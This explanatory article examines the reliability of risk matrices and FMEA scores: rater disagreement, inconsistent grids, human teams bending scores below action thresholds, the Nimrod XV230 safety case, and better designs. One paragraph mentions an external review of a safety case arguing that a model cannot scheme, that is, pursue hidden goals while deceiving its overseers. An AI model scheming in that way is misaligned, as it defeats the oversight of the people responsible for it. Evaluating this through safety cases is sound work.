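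Pinto and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate risk, but this assumes that the professionals' average is correct. In one description, the company has a dedicated incident response team, trains it regularly and documents every incident. The professionals rated this 3.3 on average, and the models' averages ranged from 1.2 to 2.8. The study doesn't show which ratings are closer to the real risk of a damaging attack. The professionals also disagreed with one another. Their ratings had an average standard deviation of 2.44, so two of them picked at random would typically differ by nearly three points, which is more than the 1.66-point difference between the average model rating and the average human one.

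Models scored higher than experts in radiotherapy and lower in security, so a company can't correct the models' scores by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. Both studies used models that developers have since replaced, such as ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-5, so the gaps may now be a different size.

Some studies report accuracy instead of agreement. *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry* (2026) reports that language models were 70% to 90% accurate when scoring severity, occurrence and detection in automotive systems. The correct answers were scores that experts had validated, so "accuracy" here means agreement with those experts. Either of Shebl's teams would have looked inaccurate if the other team's scores had been used as the correct answers.

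A high percentage of agreement can also be mostly chance. Suppose two assessors each call 90 out of 100 chatbot replies harmful. Even if they chose at random, they would both say "harmful" for about 81 replies and "harmless" for about one, agreeing on 82%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the assessors actually agree on 88%, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

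*MHSafeEval* (2026) compares a language model's severity scores for counselling conversations with human annotators' judgements, counting any score of 2 or more out of 5 as harmful. The model and the annotators agreed on 78% to 87% of conversations, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. For the security ranking, the kappa between experts and incidents was 0.20, and its margin of error included zero.

On longer scales, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement. In *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), two language models judged the severity of 60,568 errors on a nine-level scale. The weighted kappa was 0.29 when the penalty for disagreement grew in proportion to the distance between two scores, and 0.37 when it grew with the square of the distance. The usual target for high-stakes evaluations is above 0.6. The comparison is incomplete because one judge often failed to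 return a score for some models' answers.

One model's repeated ratings may agree much better. In *Catching UX Flaws in Code* (2025), GPT-4o rated the severity of website design flaws twice on a scale from 0 to 4, and the weighted kappa was mostly near or above 0.6. The task is too different from the one in *ERRORQUAKE* for a direct comparison. As with likelihood words, one model's consistency also doesn't show that its answers are right. Using several simulated experts may not solve this, since in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) their estimates varied less than those of human experts.

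### One hazard, different colours

Even a perfectly reliable scorer would get different results from different organizations' risk matrices. According to the consultancy Primatech's *Calibration of Risk Matrices*, process safety, which deals with accidents such as chemical leaks and explosions, has no industry or government standard for risk matrices. In Digital.govt.nz's *Using risk scales and matrices for your organisation*, New Zealand's government tells its agencies to use their own approved scales.

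The University of Warwick's *Risk evaluation matrix* (2017) has five likelihood rows and five severity columns, like the NHS template, and uses some of the same words. The next table shows the result of using the same likelihood word on both grids.

| Likelihood word | Severity level | NHS template | Warwick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | highest of five | high | moderate |
| Possible | middle of five | high | low |
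| Likely | middle of five | high | moderate |

At Warwick, a "low" risk needs monitoring but no further controls. The difference arises mostly because Warwick places each of these words one row lower. It uses "unlikely" only for a freak event with no known history and defines "possible" as an "unlikely sequence of events". An assessor who read the definitions would often pick a different word, but the experiments on climate and intelligence reports suggest that many people won't read them. The severity levels may not match exactly either.

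The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* notes that even the layout varies. The worst cell is at the top right of the NHS template but at the top left of the grid in MIL-STD-882C, so someone who moves between the two can't rely on position to find it.

Some of these differences are deliberate. *Is there value in a 'one size fits all' approach to risk matrices?* (Nicholls and Carroll, 2017) argues that the right grid depends on its purpose, the detail it needs and how strongly the organization wants to avoid disasters. A company that fears rare catastrophes more than its rivals can reasonably colour more high-severity cells red.

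Nicholls and Carroll also warn against using the same grid for a single accident scenario and for a whole site. Britain's safety regulator treats an annual risk of death of 1 in 1,000 as the most a worker should face. If a worker is exposed to 200 scenarios, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing that worker in a year, the combined risk is about 1 in 500, twice the limit. A grid that applied the limit to each scenario separately would still pass all 200.

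### How scoring conventions change the ranking

Other differences between grids have no such justification. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) summarizes a petroleum engineering review by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel. They searched the literature and found 527 papers. After removing repeated examples, they kept the 30 that were published in 2000 or later, promoted risk matrices as best practice and showed one in use. These papers show what advocates of matrices publish, which may differ from what oil companies do. The review also described three flaws that earlier critics had not.

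The ranking can depend on whether the scores run upwards or downwards. In most of the papers, the worst category had the highest score, but in five it had the lowest. Reversing a five-point scale turns 5 into 1, 4 into 2 and so on. If the user multiplies the scores, this can change the ranking, as it does for the two customer-service hazards.

| Hazard | Likelihood × severity, 5 is worst | Likelihood × severity, 1 is worst |
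|---|---|---|
| Record to the wrong person | 4 × 3 = 12 (first) | 2 × 3 = 6 (second) |
| Dangerous medical advice | 2 × 5 = 10 (second) | 4 × 1 = 4 (first) |

On the reversed scale, the smallest product is the most urgent. Both hazards have scores that add up to 7 on the original scale, and for a given total, the product is larger when the two scores are closer together. Upward scoring therefore ranks the hazard with the more even scores as more urgent, while downward scoring ranks the one with an extreme score as more urgent. Of the 300 pairs of cells in a five-by-five grid, 28 swap order when the scale is reversed. Adding the scores instead of multiplying them would avoid this problem.

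Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports a drilling example from a talk by Bratvold. When the scoring scale ran upward, "severe losses" took priority over a blowout, an uncontrolled release of oil or gas. Reversing the scale changed the order of priority.

The ranking can also depend on the limits between categories. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel tested this by fixing the lowest category and setting each later limit at a constant multiple of the one before. For example, if the lowest loss category ends at £100,000, the next ends at £200,000 with a multiplier of two, or £300,000 with a multiplier of three.

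| Hazard | Likelihood score | Loss | Score if limits double | Score if limits triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server failure | 4 | £150,000 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Warehouse fire | 2 | £850,000 | 2 × 5 = 10 | 2 × 3 = 6 |

The fire ranks first in one version and second in the other, although its probability and cost are the same in both. In the reviewers' test, the ranking depended on the multiplier except when they varied the loss categories with upward scoring. This example uses that arrangement, so the ranking can depend on the multiplier there too.

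The third flaw is distortion, which the reviewers measured with a "lie factor" borrowed from Edward Tufte, a specialist in the visual display of data. The lie factor is the change as drawn divided by the change in the data, so an accurate graphic has a lie factor of 1. If each severity category stands for losses ten times as large as the last, moving from 2 to 3 raises the score by 50% but the loss by 900%, for a lie factor of about 0.06. Moving from 4 to 5 raises the score by 25% and the loss by the same 900%, for a lie factor of about 0.03.

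Many matrices compress large numbers unevenly, whereas a logarithmic axis treats every tenfold increase alike. In JPT's example, one loss category runs from $100,000 to $250,000 and another from $5 million to $20 million. Each is one step on the scale, but the upper limit is 2.5 times the lower limit in the first and four times in the second. The top category has no upper limit, so losses of $20 million and $50 billion get the same score. The reviewers couldn't calculate a lie factor for any of the 30 papers because none gave enough figures.

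## Case reports of scores bent to fit thresholds

Two people may also score the same failure differently because one of them wants to keep the RPN below the threshold for action. Suppose a company must act on every failure with an RPN of 100 or more, and its team scores a failure 8 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 4 for detection. The RPN is 128, so somebody has to design a remedy, pay for it and perhaps delay the launch. If the team changes the detection score to 3, the RPN falls to 96 and the company no longer has to act, even though the product hasn't changed.

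Opportunities to bend a score are common. Of the 1,000 possible combinations of scores, 513 give an RPN of 100 or more. In 126 of those, about a quarter, lowering one score by one point brings the RPN below 100. Scorers can do this without an outright lie, because honest scorers often differ by a point. Detection is probably the easiest score to argue down. A written description of the harm usually settles severity, and repair records may contradict a low occurrence score, but detection often depends on an opinion about how well an inspection will work.

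AIAG advised against thresholds in its 2008 manual, partly because it thought teams would spend their time justifying a lower occurrence or detection score instead of dealing with the cause of the failure. The manual also gave an example in which a threshold of 100 selects the wrong failure even though nobody has bent a score.

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN | Action required? |
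|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 | no |
| B | 7 | 4 | 4 | 112 | yes |

AIAG would start with A because of its severity. That rule is sensible, but A isn't necessarily the larger risk, because B happens 75 times as often on the occurrence scale that Xie reproduces.

Other bodies gave similar advice. In the 2009 edition of J1739, SAE put less emphasis on the threshold as the main trigger for action. The consultancy Quality-One tells users of its reference card that no RPN makes action mandatory or automatically excuses a team from acting. Barsalou notes that customers in the North American car industry required suppliers to conform to the AIAG manual, so a supplier could have quoted it to a customer who insisted on a threshold.

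### The Nimrod hazard log

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a hot air pipe in the lower fuselage, where the crew could not fight the fire. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the wider causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The aircraft had a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the safety case between 2001 and 2004, and a Ministry of Defence project team finished it in 2005. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, which reprints the review's executive summary, describes what happened to hazard H73, the risk of a fire at the hot air pipe.

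BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and H73 was both. The project team then rated the outstanding hazards itself, classing H73 as "tolerable". Its leader, George Baber, later told the inquest that the explosion had been graded "improbable". According to Army Technology, he said it should have had a higher grade, which would have called for further action. As with the RPN of 96 in the earlier example, the likelihood category determined whether anyone had to act.

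The rating for fuel leaks was just as important and easier to check, and Britain's Military Aviation Authority compares it with the maintenance record in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*. The safety case cited in-service data and rated a leak from a fuel coupling "improbable", or once in a million flying hours. The record shows 30 such leaks a year in 1988 and one a fortnight by 2006. At the claimed rate, 26 leaks a year would take 26 million flying hours, or nearly 3,000 aircraft flying day and night. The gap would be smaller if the estimate applied separately to each of an aircraft's many couplings, but the Authority still considers the rating far too optimistic.

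The safety case also contained false claims about what protected the aircraft from fire.

| Claim in the safety case | Condition of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A system would detect and suppress a fire in this zone | The zone had neither detection nor suppression |
| The hot air pipe was in use only during engine start | Crews used it throughout the flight to supply extra air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the surface of the pipe cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in others |

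The Military Aviation Authority suggests that the claim about fire suppression may also have discouraged people from thinking harder about the hazard. Someone who believes a fire would go out by itself has little reason to question how often fuel leaks.

A more accurate leak rating would still not have covered the most likely cause of the accident, which Haddon-Cave concluded was fuel overflowing during refuelling. He ranked a leaking coupling as the second most likely source. The safety case omitted the overflow hazard, although earlier flights had shown that escaped fuel could run back along the aircraft and re-enter it. A proper assessment of H73 could still have prevented the accident, because the same pipe would have ignited fuel from either source.

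### Carelessness and motive

Haddon-Cave blames most of this on carelessness. He calls the project team "sloppy and complacent" and finds that it gave the work to a fairly junior person without adequate supervision. Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. QinetiQ signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of the company's reports.

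Haddon-Cave's finding of deliberate conduct is narrower and concerns missing ratings. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had completed the task, and he concludes that it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open and unclassified. The summary contains no finding that anyone chose "improbable" or "tolerable" to avoid paying for a remedy.

The ministry's logistics organization had a target of cutting its output costs by 20% in five years, and Haddon-Cave thinks the cuts and reorganizations distracted people from airworthiness. This pressure may have made an expensive hazard unwelcome, but it isn't evidence that anyone altered a score. The Nimrod is therefore a weak example of threshold gaming. It is a strong example of a badly mistaken rating that removed the need to act, which an auditor looking only for cheating could have missed.

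In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) complained that safety cases written only for compliance tend to give the answer the customer or designer wants. This was his judgement after examining the field closely, but he gave no figures for how often it happens. He had earlier recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that their writers would not start by assuming the system was safe.

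The same mistakes occur outside aviation. In the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, Hugh Pennington compares the Nimrod with a butcher's food safety plan, which contained physically impossible claims about cooling meat that inspectors did not notice. As with the Nimrod, the plan also left out the most important hazard, the handling of bought-in products, which caused an outbreak.

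### Splitting one hazard into several

A team can also get below a threshold without understating anything, by splitting a failure into its separate causes. Suppose a failure has a severity of 7, an occurrence of 5 and a detection score of 3, for an RPN of 105. On Xie's scale, an occurrence of 5 means 1 in 400. If five equally common causes produce the failure, the team can give each its own line at 1 in 2,000, which is an occurrence of 4. If severity and detection stay the same, each line has an RPN of 84.

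| Worksheet | Frequency of each line | RPN of each line | Lines at 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 1 in 400 | 7 × 5 × 3 = 105 | 1 |
| Five lines | 1 in 2,000 | 7 × 4 × 3 = 84 | 0 |

The five lines together still describe a failure that affects 1 in 400 products, but checking the scores one at a time would not reveal the problem because every score is correct. Splitting a failure is often justified, since a loose wire and a software fault need different remedies. Reviewers can distinguish a justified split from one that hides a risk by adding the frequencies back together and rating the shared effect as well as each cause.

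Claiming credit for a planned control is harder to defend. Suppose the company with the customer-service agent lowers the RPN for dangerous medical advice as soon as it approves the budget for the filter. The score will be too low until the filter is running, and will stay too low if the company cancels the project. The Nimrod case was worse because the fire suppression system had never existed in that part of the aircraft.

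### How to detect bent scores in a register

Haddon-Cave investigated the Nimrod because it exploded. An inquiry like his can reconstruct meetings and trace a single rating through several organizations, which no survey could do. But it cannot show how many other aircraft had equally poor hazard logs and landed safely, or how many teams lowered a score by a point without anyone checking. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) similarly says that sceptics of safety cases can cite famous failures such as the Nimrod, but that statistically meaningful data on the effects of safety cases are hard to obtain.

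A single accident does not prove that "improbable" was the wrong rating, because improbable events occasionally happen. The leak record is much better evidence because that information existed before the crash.

Researchers could estimate how often people bend scores by collecting many completed registers from hospitals, projects or government departments and looking for scores bunched just below the escalation line. However, some bunching would appear even if nobody bent the scores. Of the 1,000 possible score combinations, 78 give an RPN from 80 to 99, but only 42 give one from 100 to 119. A team that picked scores at random would therefore have nearly twice as many failures just below a threshold of 100 as just above it. On the NHS template, the "extreme" band begins at 15, and no two scores multiply to 13 or 14. Every hazard just under the line therefore scores 12, so a cluster of 12s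 would not by itself show that anyone had bent the scores.

Comparing the same organization's scores before and after it moved a threshold would be more informative. If a hospital lowered its escalation threshold from 15 to 12 and many hazards promptly dropped from 12 to 9 or 10 without new controls, the new scores would probably not be honest.

Auditors could also have independent staff re-score a sample of entries, some just below the threshold and some far from it, without seeing the original scores or knowing the threshold. If the new scorers are stricter, scores in both groups should rise, but if people bent the original scores to avoid action, those just below the threshold should rise more. The comparison is necessary because honest disagreement can be very large, as it was between Shebl's two hospital teams, which had no threshold to avoid.

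### Making scores harder to bend

The simplest protection is to stop detection from cancelling out severity. Quality-One's card has a separate grid for critical and significant characteristics that uses only severity and occurrence. Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number Scores* gives a similar table on five-point scales. In that table, a catastrophic failure that happens even a "few" times is unacceptable, however good the inspection. Changing the detection score would therefore achieve nothing. Lowering occurrence from "few" to "unlikely" would still make the failure tolerable if the company reduced the risk as far as it reasonably could, but an auditor can at least compare an occurrence score with records. An action priority table would also prevent the manipulation in the opening example, because it rates the failure medium with either detection score,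 but it has its own thresholds that scores could be adjusted to fit.

Bioprocess Online also calls for a written justification whenever a company accepts a risk. A written reason gives a reviewer more to check than a bare score of 3, but it only helps if somebody reads it and looks up the evidence. The Nimrod's leak rating came with a reason, the in-service data, but nobody compared the rating with the actual leaks.

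Good record-keeping makes it harder to change entries unnoticed. Under the Ministry of Defence's *Hazard Log* guidance, normally only an administrator can add, edit or close an entry, while everyone else can read it. A status field can show that a hazard's mitigation has yet to be confirmed, which distinguishes a planned control from a working one. The ministry's *SMP11. Hazard Log* adds that staff should close and mark an irrelevant hazard instead of deleting it. An auditor could then see that five small hazards had replaced a large one.

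Independent review is the most ambitious safeguard, and it depends heavily on who does it. In a 2007 procedure, the Ministry of Defence had an independent safety auditor endorse major changes to risk estimates, and listed accident and incident history among the possible inputs. The Nimrod project also had an independent adviser, but the adviser didn't read the reports. Haddon-Cave complained more generally that auditors of safety cases check the process instead of the substance. Such an auditor would confirm that every hazard had a score and a signature without checking whether fuel really leaked once in a million hours.

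Outside reviewers who examine the substance of a safety case can find gaps in it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals while deceiving its overseers. The reviewers found limitations in the evidence on hazards and risks, and judged that the test results only weakly supported the claims. They recommend such reviews to counter the confirmation bias of people who write safety cases. However, they applied the standard for a decision to deploy a model, which may be stricter than a research exercise needs. One review also can't show that external review leads to safer decisions.

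Outside assessors are independent but may know little about the system. Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces to stop outsourcing safety cases to industry and to give front-line operators and maintainers a major part in writing them. Working in-house is not enough by itself, since the ministry's own team rated H73 "tolerable". But hardly anyone at the Nimrod's base knew that the safety case existed, and a mechanic who had been repairing fuel leaks would have doubted that leaks were improbable.

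## The case for risk matrices and rules for designing them

The case for risk matrices starts from a practical need, since an organization that dropped its matrix because staff had distorted some scores would still have to decide which hazards to deal with first. In *What's right with risk matrices?*, Talbot (2017) argues that a matrix keeps a workshop focused and prompts discussion that can be worth more than the rating itself. The UK Ministry of Defence says that non-specialists understand a matrix easily, and recommends one for a first screening of hazards early in a project and later for deciding which manager must review each risk.

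### What evidence supports the defence

A matrix is quick to use, but it is harder to establish whether the discussion it prompts improves decisions. In an invented example of Talbot's, a team rates minor injuries from slipping on a wet kitchen floor as "unlikely", checks the incident reports, finds more than seven cases in ten years and changes the rating to "possible". The team could have learned this from the reports without a matrix. Krisper recounts a warning from Douglas Hubbard, who writes on measuring risk, that talking about risks can give people a sense of achievement whether or not they manage the risks any better.

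Talbot also expects independent teams to reach similar rankings if they define the risks and categories well. The closest test so far is Shebl's comparison of two hospital teams, whose rankings agreed only moderately even though they used the same guidelines and scales. But the teams were doing an FMEA and also had to identify the failures themselves.

Another argument for risk matrices is that hard data are often missing or out of date. If a city makes smoke detectors compulsory, its last ten years of fire statistics may be of little use. This is a good reason to record expert judgement, but a team can record it as a numerical range just as easily as in a coloured cell.

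Better evidence supports the claim that numerical models can also mislead. Goerlandt and Reniers (2016), in *On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams*, note that critics often fault quantitative risk analysis for neglecting uncertainty, and that reviews of shipping and offshore oil and gas confirmed that this happens.

In *Yet another article about risk matrices*, a later reply to critics, Talbot (2023) points out that many highly successful organizations use matrices. Many unsuccessful ones do too, and he found no evidence linking the use of matrices to an organization's survival.

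No published study seems to have compared real decisions made with and without a matrix. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel looked for scientific studies showing that matrices improve risk management and found none, according to the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE). Talbot agrees that there is little research on the benefits. Baybutt's 2015 slides on process safety, *Addressing Issues in the Design and Use of Risk Matrices*, list "no validation" among the basic features of risk matrices. The closest comparison is the trial by Sutherland and colleagues, in which people made much the same choices about imaginary floods whether they saw a matrix or a paragraph of text.

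Defenders and critics also disagree about why so many ratings fall in the middle of the grid. Hubbard found that 75% of the scores in a set of information technology projects were 3 or 4 out of 5, and critics blame a habit of avoiding extremes. Talbot argues instead that companies have usually either dealt with risks that are both likely and disastrous or gone out of business, and that they rarely record trivial ones. He may be right, but the matrix would still separate the remaining risks poorly. If three-quarters of the scores on each axis were 3 or 4, and the axes were independent, 56% of risks would fall in four of the 25 cells.

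### Logarithmic axes

The most useful fix is to make each category wider than the one before by a constant factor. Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, argues that such logarithmic axes better separate hazards that vary enormously in size. On the following scales, the factor is ten.

| Rank | Annual probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% to 0.01% | £1,000 to £10,000 |
| 2 | 0.01% to 0.1% | £10,000 to £100,000 |
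| 3 | 0.1% to 1% | £100,000 to £1 million |
| 4 | 1% to 10% | £1 million to £10 million |
| 5 | 10% to 100% | £10 million to £100 million |

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

log(quantitative risk) = log(probability) + log(loss)

An equal-risk line, which is curved on ordinary axes, therefore becomes a straight diagonal. Moving up one likelihood rank and down one severity rank leaves the risk unchanged.

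In the cell with likelihood 2 and severity 3, risks range from £10 a year (0.01% of £100,000) to £1,000 a year (0.1% of £1 million). Two risks in this cell can therefore differ a hundredfold, as they can in every other cell. Cells whose ranks add up to the same total lie on one diagonal and cover the same range.

| Sum of ranks | Quantitative risk per year |
|---|---|
| 5 | £10 to £1,000 |
| 6 | £100 to £10,000 |
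| 7 | £1,000 to £100,000 |

Ranges on neighbouring diagonals overlap, so rank reversals are still possible, but the error is at most tenfold, as when a risk of £100 ranks above one of £1,000. If risks are spread evenly within the cells on the logarithmic scale, 1 in 24 pairs from neighbouring diagonals will be in the wrong order. Risks two diagonals apart cannot be reversed. Ordinary axes that start at zero do not limit reversals in this way.

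Colouring the cells brings back some of the range compression. If red covers three diagonals, two red risks can differ by a factor of 10,000. Cox's colouring rules still require at least one diagonal between red and green.

Injuries are harder to put on a logarithmic scale than money, because somebody has to decide what is ten times as bad as a broken leg. An example from the UK Ministry of Defence measures severity in "fatalities and weighted injuries", counting each injury as a fraction of a death. The fractions are value judgements, but at least they are written down. Readers also struggle with unequal steps, as the comprehension trials found. The UK's 2020 National Risk Register therefore used a matrix whose cells grow with the risk, according to Sutherland and Protopopescu.

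### Why ranks should be added

On these axes, ranks should be added, because each acts as a logarithm. Adding two ranks is equivalent to multiplying a probability by a loss. Multiplying the ranks would be like multiplying the logarithms, which has no useful meaning.

| Cell (likelihood, severity) | Quantitative risk per year | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5 | £100 to £10,000 | 6 | 5 |
| 2, 3 | £10 to £1,000 | 5 | 6 |

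The first cell represents ten times as much risk as the second, but its product is lower. Talbot is therefore wrong to write in his 2017 article that multiplying would set the same priorities as adding. In his 2023 reply, he takes the opposite view and warns that multiplying sets matrices up to fail.

On a five-by-five grid, this reversal affects only 4 of the 300 pairs of cells. A more common problem is that multiplication gives different scores to cells that cover the same range of risk, such as (1, 5), (2, 4) and (3, 3), whose products are 5, 8 and 9.

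Krisper objects to both adding and multiplying ranks, since ordinal scales allow neither. That is correct for ranks that only give an order. But if each step multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor, the ranks also show how far apart the categories are, and adding them makes sense. Both axes must use the same factor. If severity increased tenfold at each step and likelihood only doubled, one severity rank would have to count as much as 3.3 likelihood ranks.

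Some industries already add scores to rate risk. The UK Ministry of Defence reproduces a shipping matrix from the International Maritime Organization in which the risk index is the sum of a frequency index and a severity index. In the car industry, ISO 26262 adds ranks for severity, exposure and controllability, as Krisper explains. Totals of 7 to 10 correspond to four increasingly strict safety levels, and lower totals require only ordinary quality management.

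Adding also lets a designer give each cell a practical meaning. In one of Baybutt's matrices, the number in a cell is the required risk reduction in powers of ten. A death expected up to once in 2,000 years gets a 1, so the company must make it ten times rarer. The risk is tolerable at once in 20,000 years. A manager can check whether a new valve or alarm achieves that reduction, which would be impossible if the cell were labelled "high".

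### What each entry should contain

Numbers on the axes do not help if people disagree about what they are rating. Talbot says every risk statement should name the consequence, the asset at risk, the source of the danger and the event. "Compromise of sensitive information", for example, could mean a competitor spying or an employee posting the wrong file online. These have different probabilities and need different remedies.

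One event can also have several outcomes. Talbot would enter a slip on a wet floor three times, as a minor injury, a major injury and a death. If one slip in 10,000 is fatal, pairing the frequency of all slips with the severity of a death overstates the risk by four ranks.

Each likelihood also needs a stated period. Take a hazard with a 2% chance of occurring in a year.

| Period | Probability | Likelihood rank |
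|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.08% | 2 |
| One year | 2% | 4 |
| Ten years | 18% | 5 |

Exposure matters too, which is why MIL-STD-882C has separate descriptions for a single item and a whole fleet. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that two systems rated on the same matrix may not be comparable, because they may differ in how many people use them and how often.

A vague exposure scale can greatly affect development effort. In the examples that accompany ISO 26262, one rank covers situations that occur a few times a year for most drivers, and the next covers those that occur at least once a month for an average driver. Krisper points out that the standard doesn't specify how many drivers count as "most", or where a situation that occurs six times a year belongs. He estimates that lowering a borderline total by one point, which moves it from the strictest safety level to the next, can halve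 the development effort.

Experts who know the grid may choose estimates that keep a risk away from senior managers, according to the UK Ministry of Defence. A facilitator can reduce this temptation by collecting probabilities and losses before looking up the cells.

### A separate mark for weak knowledge

A team may give two hazards the same 1% annual probability, one from 20 years of records and the other from a guess about a new machine. Both would go in the same row of the matrix, but a manager might reasonably want extra protection against the second. Aven (2017) proposes extended matrices that add a judgement of how strong the supporting knowledge is, in *Improving risk characterisations in practical situations by highlighting knowledge aspects*. Analysts using this method also rank the assumptions behind the analysis and look for possible surprises.

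Goerlandt and Reniers reproduce a widely used rating scheme. Knowledge is strong if all of the following are true, and weak if the opposite of even one of them is true:

- The assumptions are very reasonable.
- There are plenty of reliable data.
- Experts broadly agree.
- The process is well understood, and models predict it accurately.

Everything in between is medium. An analyst can show the result as the size of a bubble on the grid, so that a low rating based on a guess looks different from one based on records.

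The mark needs a precise definition as much as the axes do. Suppose there are plenty of reliable data on a hazard but experts disagree about it. Under the scheme above, the knowledge counts as weak. It would count as medium if the strong and weak ratings each required all their conditions to be met, and as both strong and weak if each required only one.

Nijs Jan Duijm, a Danish safety researcher, suggests drawing a box around the area in which the true risk probably lies. According to Goerlandt and Reniers, he also recommends logarithmic scales, colours that never become milder as likelihood or severity rises, and a continuous diagram instead of cells. A continuous diagram avoids the rounding that moves a hazard into another category when an estimate changes slightly. But Goerlandt and Reniers found it unclear what the edges of Duijm's boxes represent. A box that contains the true value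 half the time is much smaller than one that contains it 95% of the time, so the designer has to state how likely the box is to contain the true value.

There is little evidence yet that these marks improve decisions. *Evaluating risk analyst views on uncertainty and knowledge aspects* (Thekdi and Aven, 2025) asked analysts which kinds of risk statement they preferred and trusted, so it measured opinions rather than results. *The Use of Expert Knowledge in the Danish National Risk Profile* (Taarup, 2025) calls for more debate about how well strength-of-knowledge ratings work in national risk reports.

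### Checking the total and avoiding close comparisons

On tenfold axes, splitting a hazard into ten equally likely causes lowers each entry by one rank. To catch this, a reviewer can count ten risks on one diagonal as roughly one risk on the next diagonal up. Thirty risks, each with ranks that add up to 5, total between £300 and £30,000 a year. This estimate is crude, but it can't be made from a matrix with purely verbal categories.

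The total risk across scenarios also matters for limits on deaths, as Nicholls and Carroll's 200 scenarios showed. In Baybutt's examples, a site tolerates a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death for any individual, and a matrix accepts each fatal scenario at up to 1 in 20,000 a year, so two scenarios at that limit would bring a worker's risk to the maximum the site tolerates.

Primatech, Baybutt's consultancy, recommends separate matrices for risk to individuals and risk to groups. An explosion that kills 100 people once in a million years adds very little to each person's risk, but a company may still consider it unacceptable.

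Talbot says that registers of several hundred risks usually shrink to between 30 and 50 once somebody groups related entries, and that treating the ten worst typically deals with the next 20 as well. He bases this on his experience as a consultant and gives no data. Grouping is also in tension with his advice to define each risk narrowly. If a team merges ten entries, it has to add their frequencies, or the merged entry will seem no riskier than any one of them.

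Because one cell can hold risks that differ a hundredfold, a matrix is no use for close comparisons. The UK Ministry of Defence tells staff not to use one to check whether a system meets a numerical target, or as the only method for a complex or very dangerous problem. Talbot thinks it hardly matters whether a risk is third or fourth on the list. But if there is only enough money to reduce the first three, the team needs better estimates of the risks and the cost of reducing them.

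### A redesign for weather warnings

In August 2025, Taggart and Wilke published a matrix for weather warnings that follows several of these rules. Their example covers heavy rain in Sydney over 24 hours. The severity categories are more than 100 mm, more than 150 mm and more than 200 mm. The likelihood categories begin at 0%, 10%, 40% and 70%.

The forecaster can account for both a likely minor event and an unlikely disaster. For each amount of rain, the forecaster estimates the probability of exceeding it and marks one cell in the column for that amount. The most serious colour among the marked cells becomes the warning. In the example, a 66% chance of more than 100 mm counts as "likely", and the forecast as a whole leads to an orange warning.

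The severity categories are nested, so the category for more than 100 mm includes any amount over 200 mm. Taggart and Wilke explain the reason for nesting with two forecasts on a grid whose categories do not overlap.

| | Moderate | Severe | Extreme | At least moderate | Warning without nesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast A | 9% | 9% | 9% | 27% | none |
| Forecast B | 11% | 0% | 0% | 11% | yellow |

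Forecast A is clearly more threatening, but splitting the danger into three parts keeps each part below 10%. With nested categories, the full 27% counts, which produces at least a yellow warning. Risk registers have the same splitting problem, which nesting removes within a single hazard.

In Taggart and Wilke's matrix, the bottom row and left column never produce a warning. The UK Met Office's matrix has some yellow cells in its bottom row, which covers every probability below 20%. Taken literally, those cells would mean a permanent warning, although Taggart and Wilke accept that the Met Office requires some small likelihood in practice. A chemical plant would need a much lower first cut-off than Taggart and Wilke's, because a 9% chance of an explosion would fall in their bottom row and produce no warning.

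The larger advance is a scoring method for checking forecasts against the weather that follows. A forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting honest probabilities and following the warning rules. Taggart and Wilke tested the method on artificial data and illustrated it with rainfall forecasts for Tropical Cyclone Jasper, which struck Queensland in 2023. The score measures the quality of the predictions but doesn't measure whether people who receive the warnings make better decisions. A company whose worst hazard might occur once a century would also have to wait very long for enough outcomes to score.

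### Ranges and simulation instead of a grid

Critics of these rules make the strong argument that a team able to put numerical limits on every probability and loss has already done most of a quantitative assessment, so it could leave out the matrix. Krisper, drawing on Hubbard, recommends estimating a plausible range for each input and then running a Monte Carlo simulation.

For each simulated year, a computer draws a probability and a loss from the ranges for each hazard, simulates at random which hazards occur, and adds up the losses. After thousands of simulated years, it plots a loss exceedance curve, which shows the chance of losing more than any given amount. The company compares this curve with the losses it is willing to risk. The curve combines the losses from all the hazards, shows the uncertainty, and can include causes that hazards share if somebody models them.

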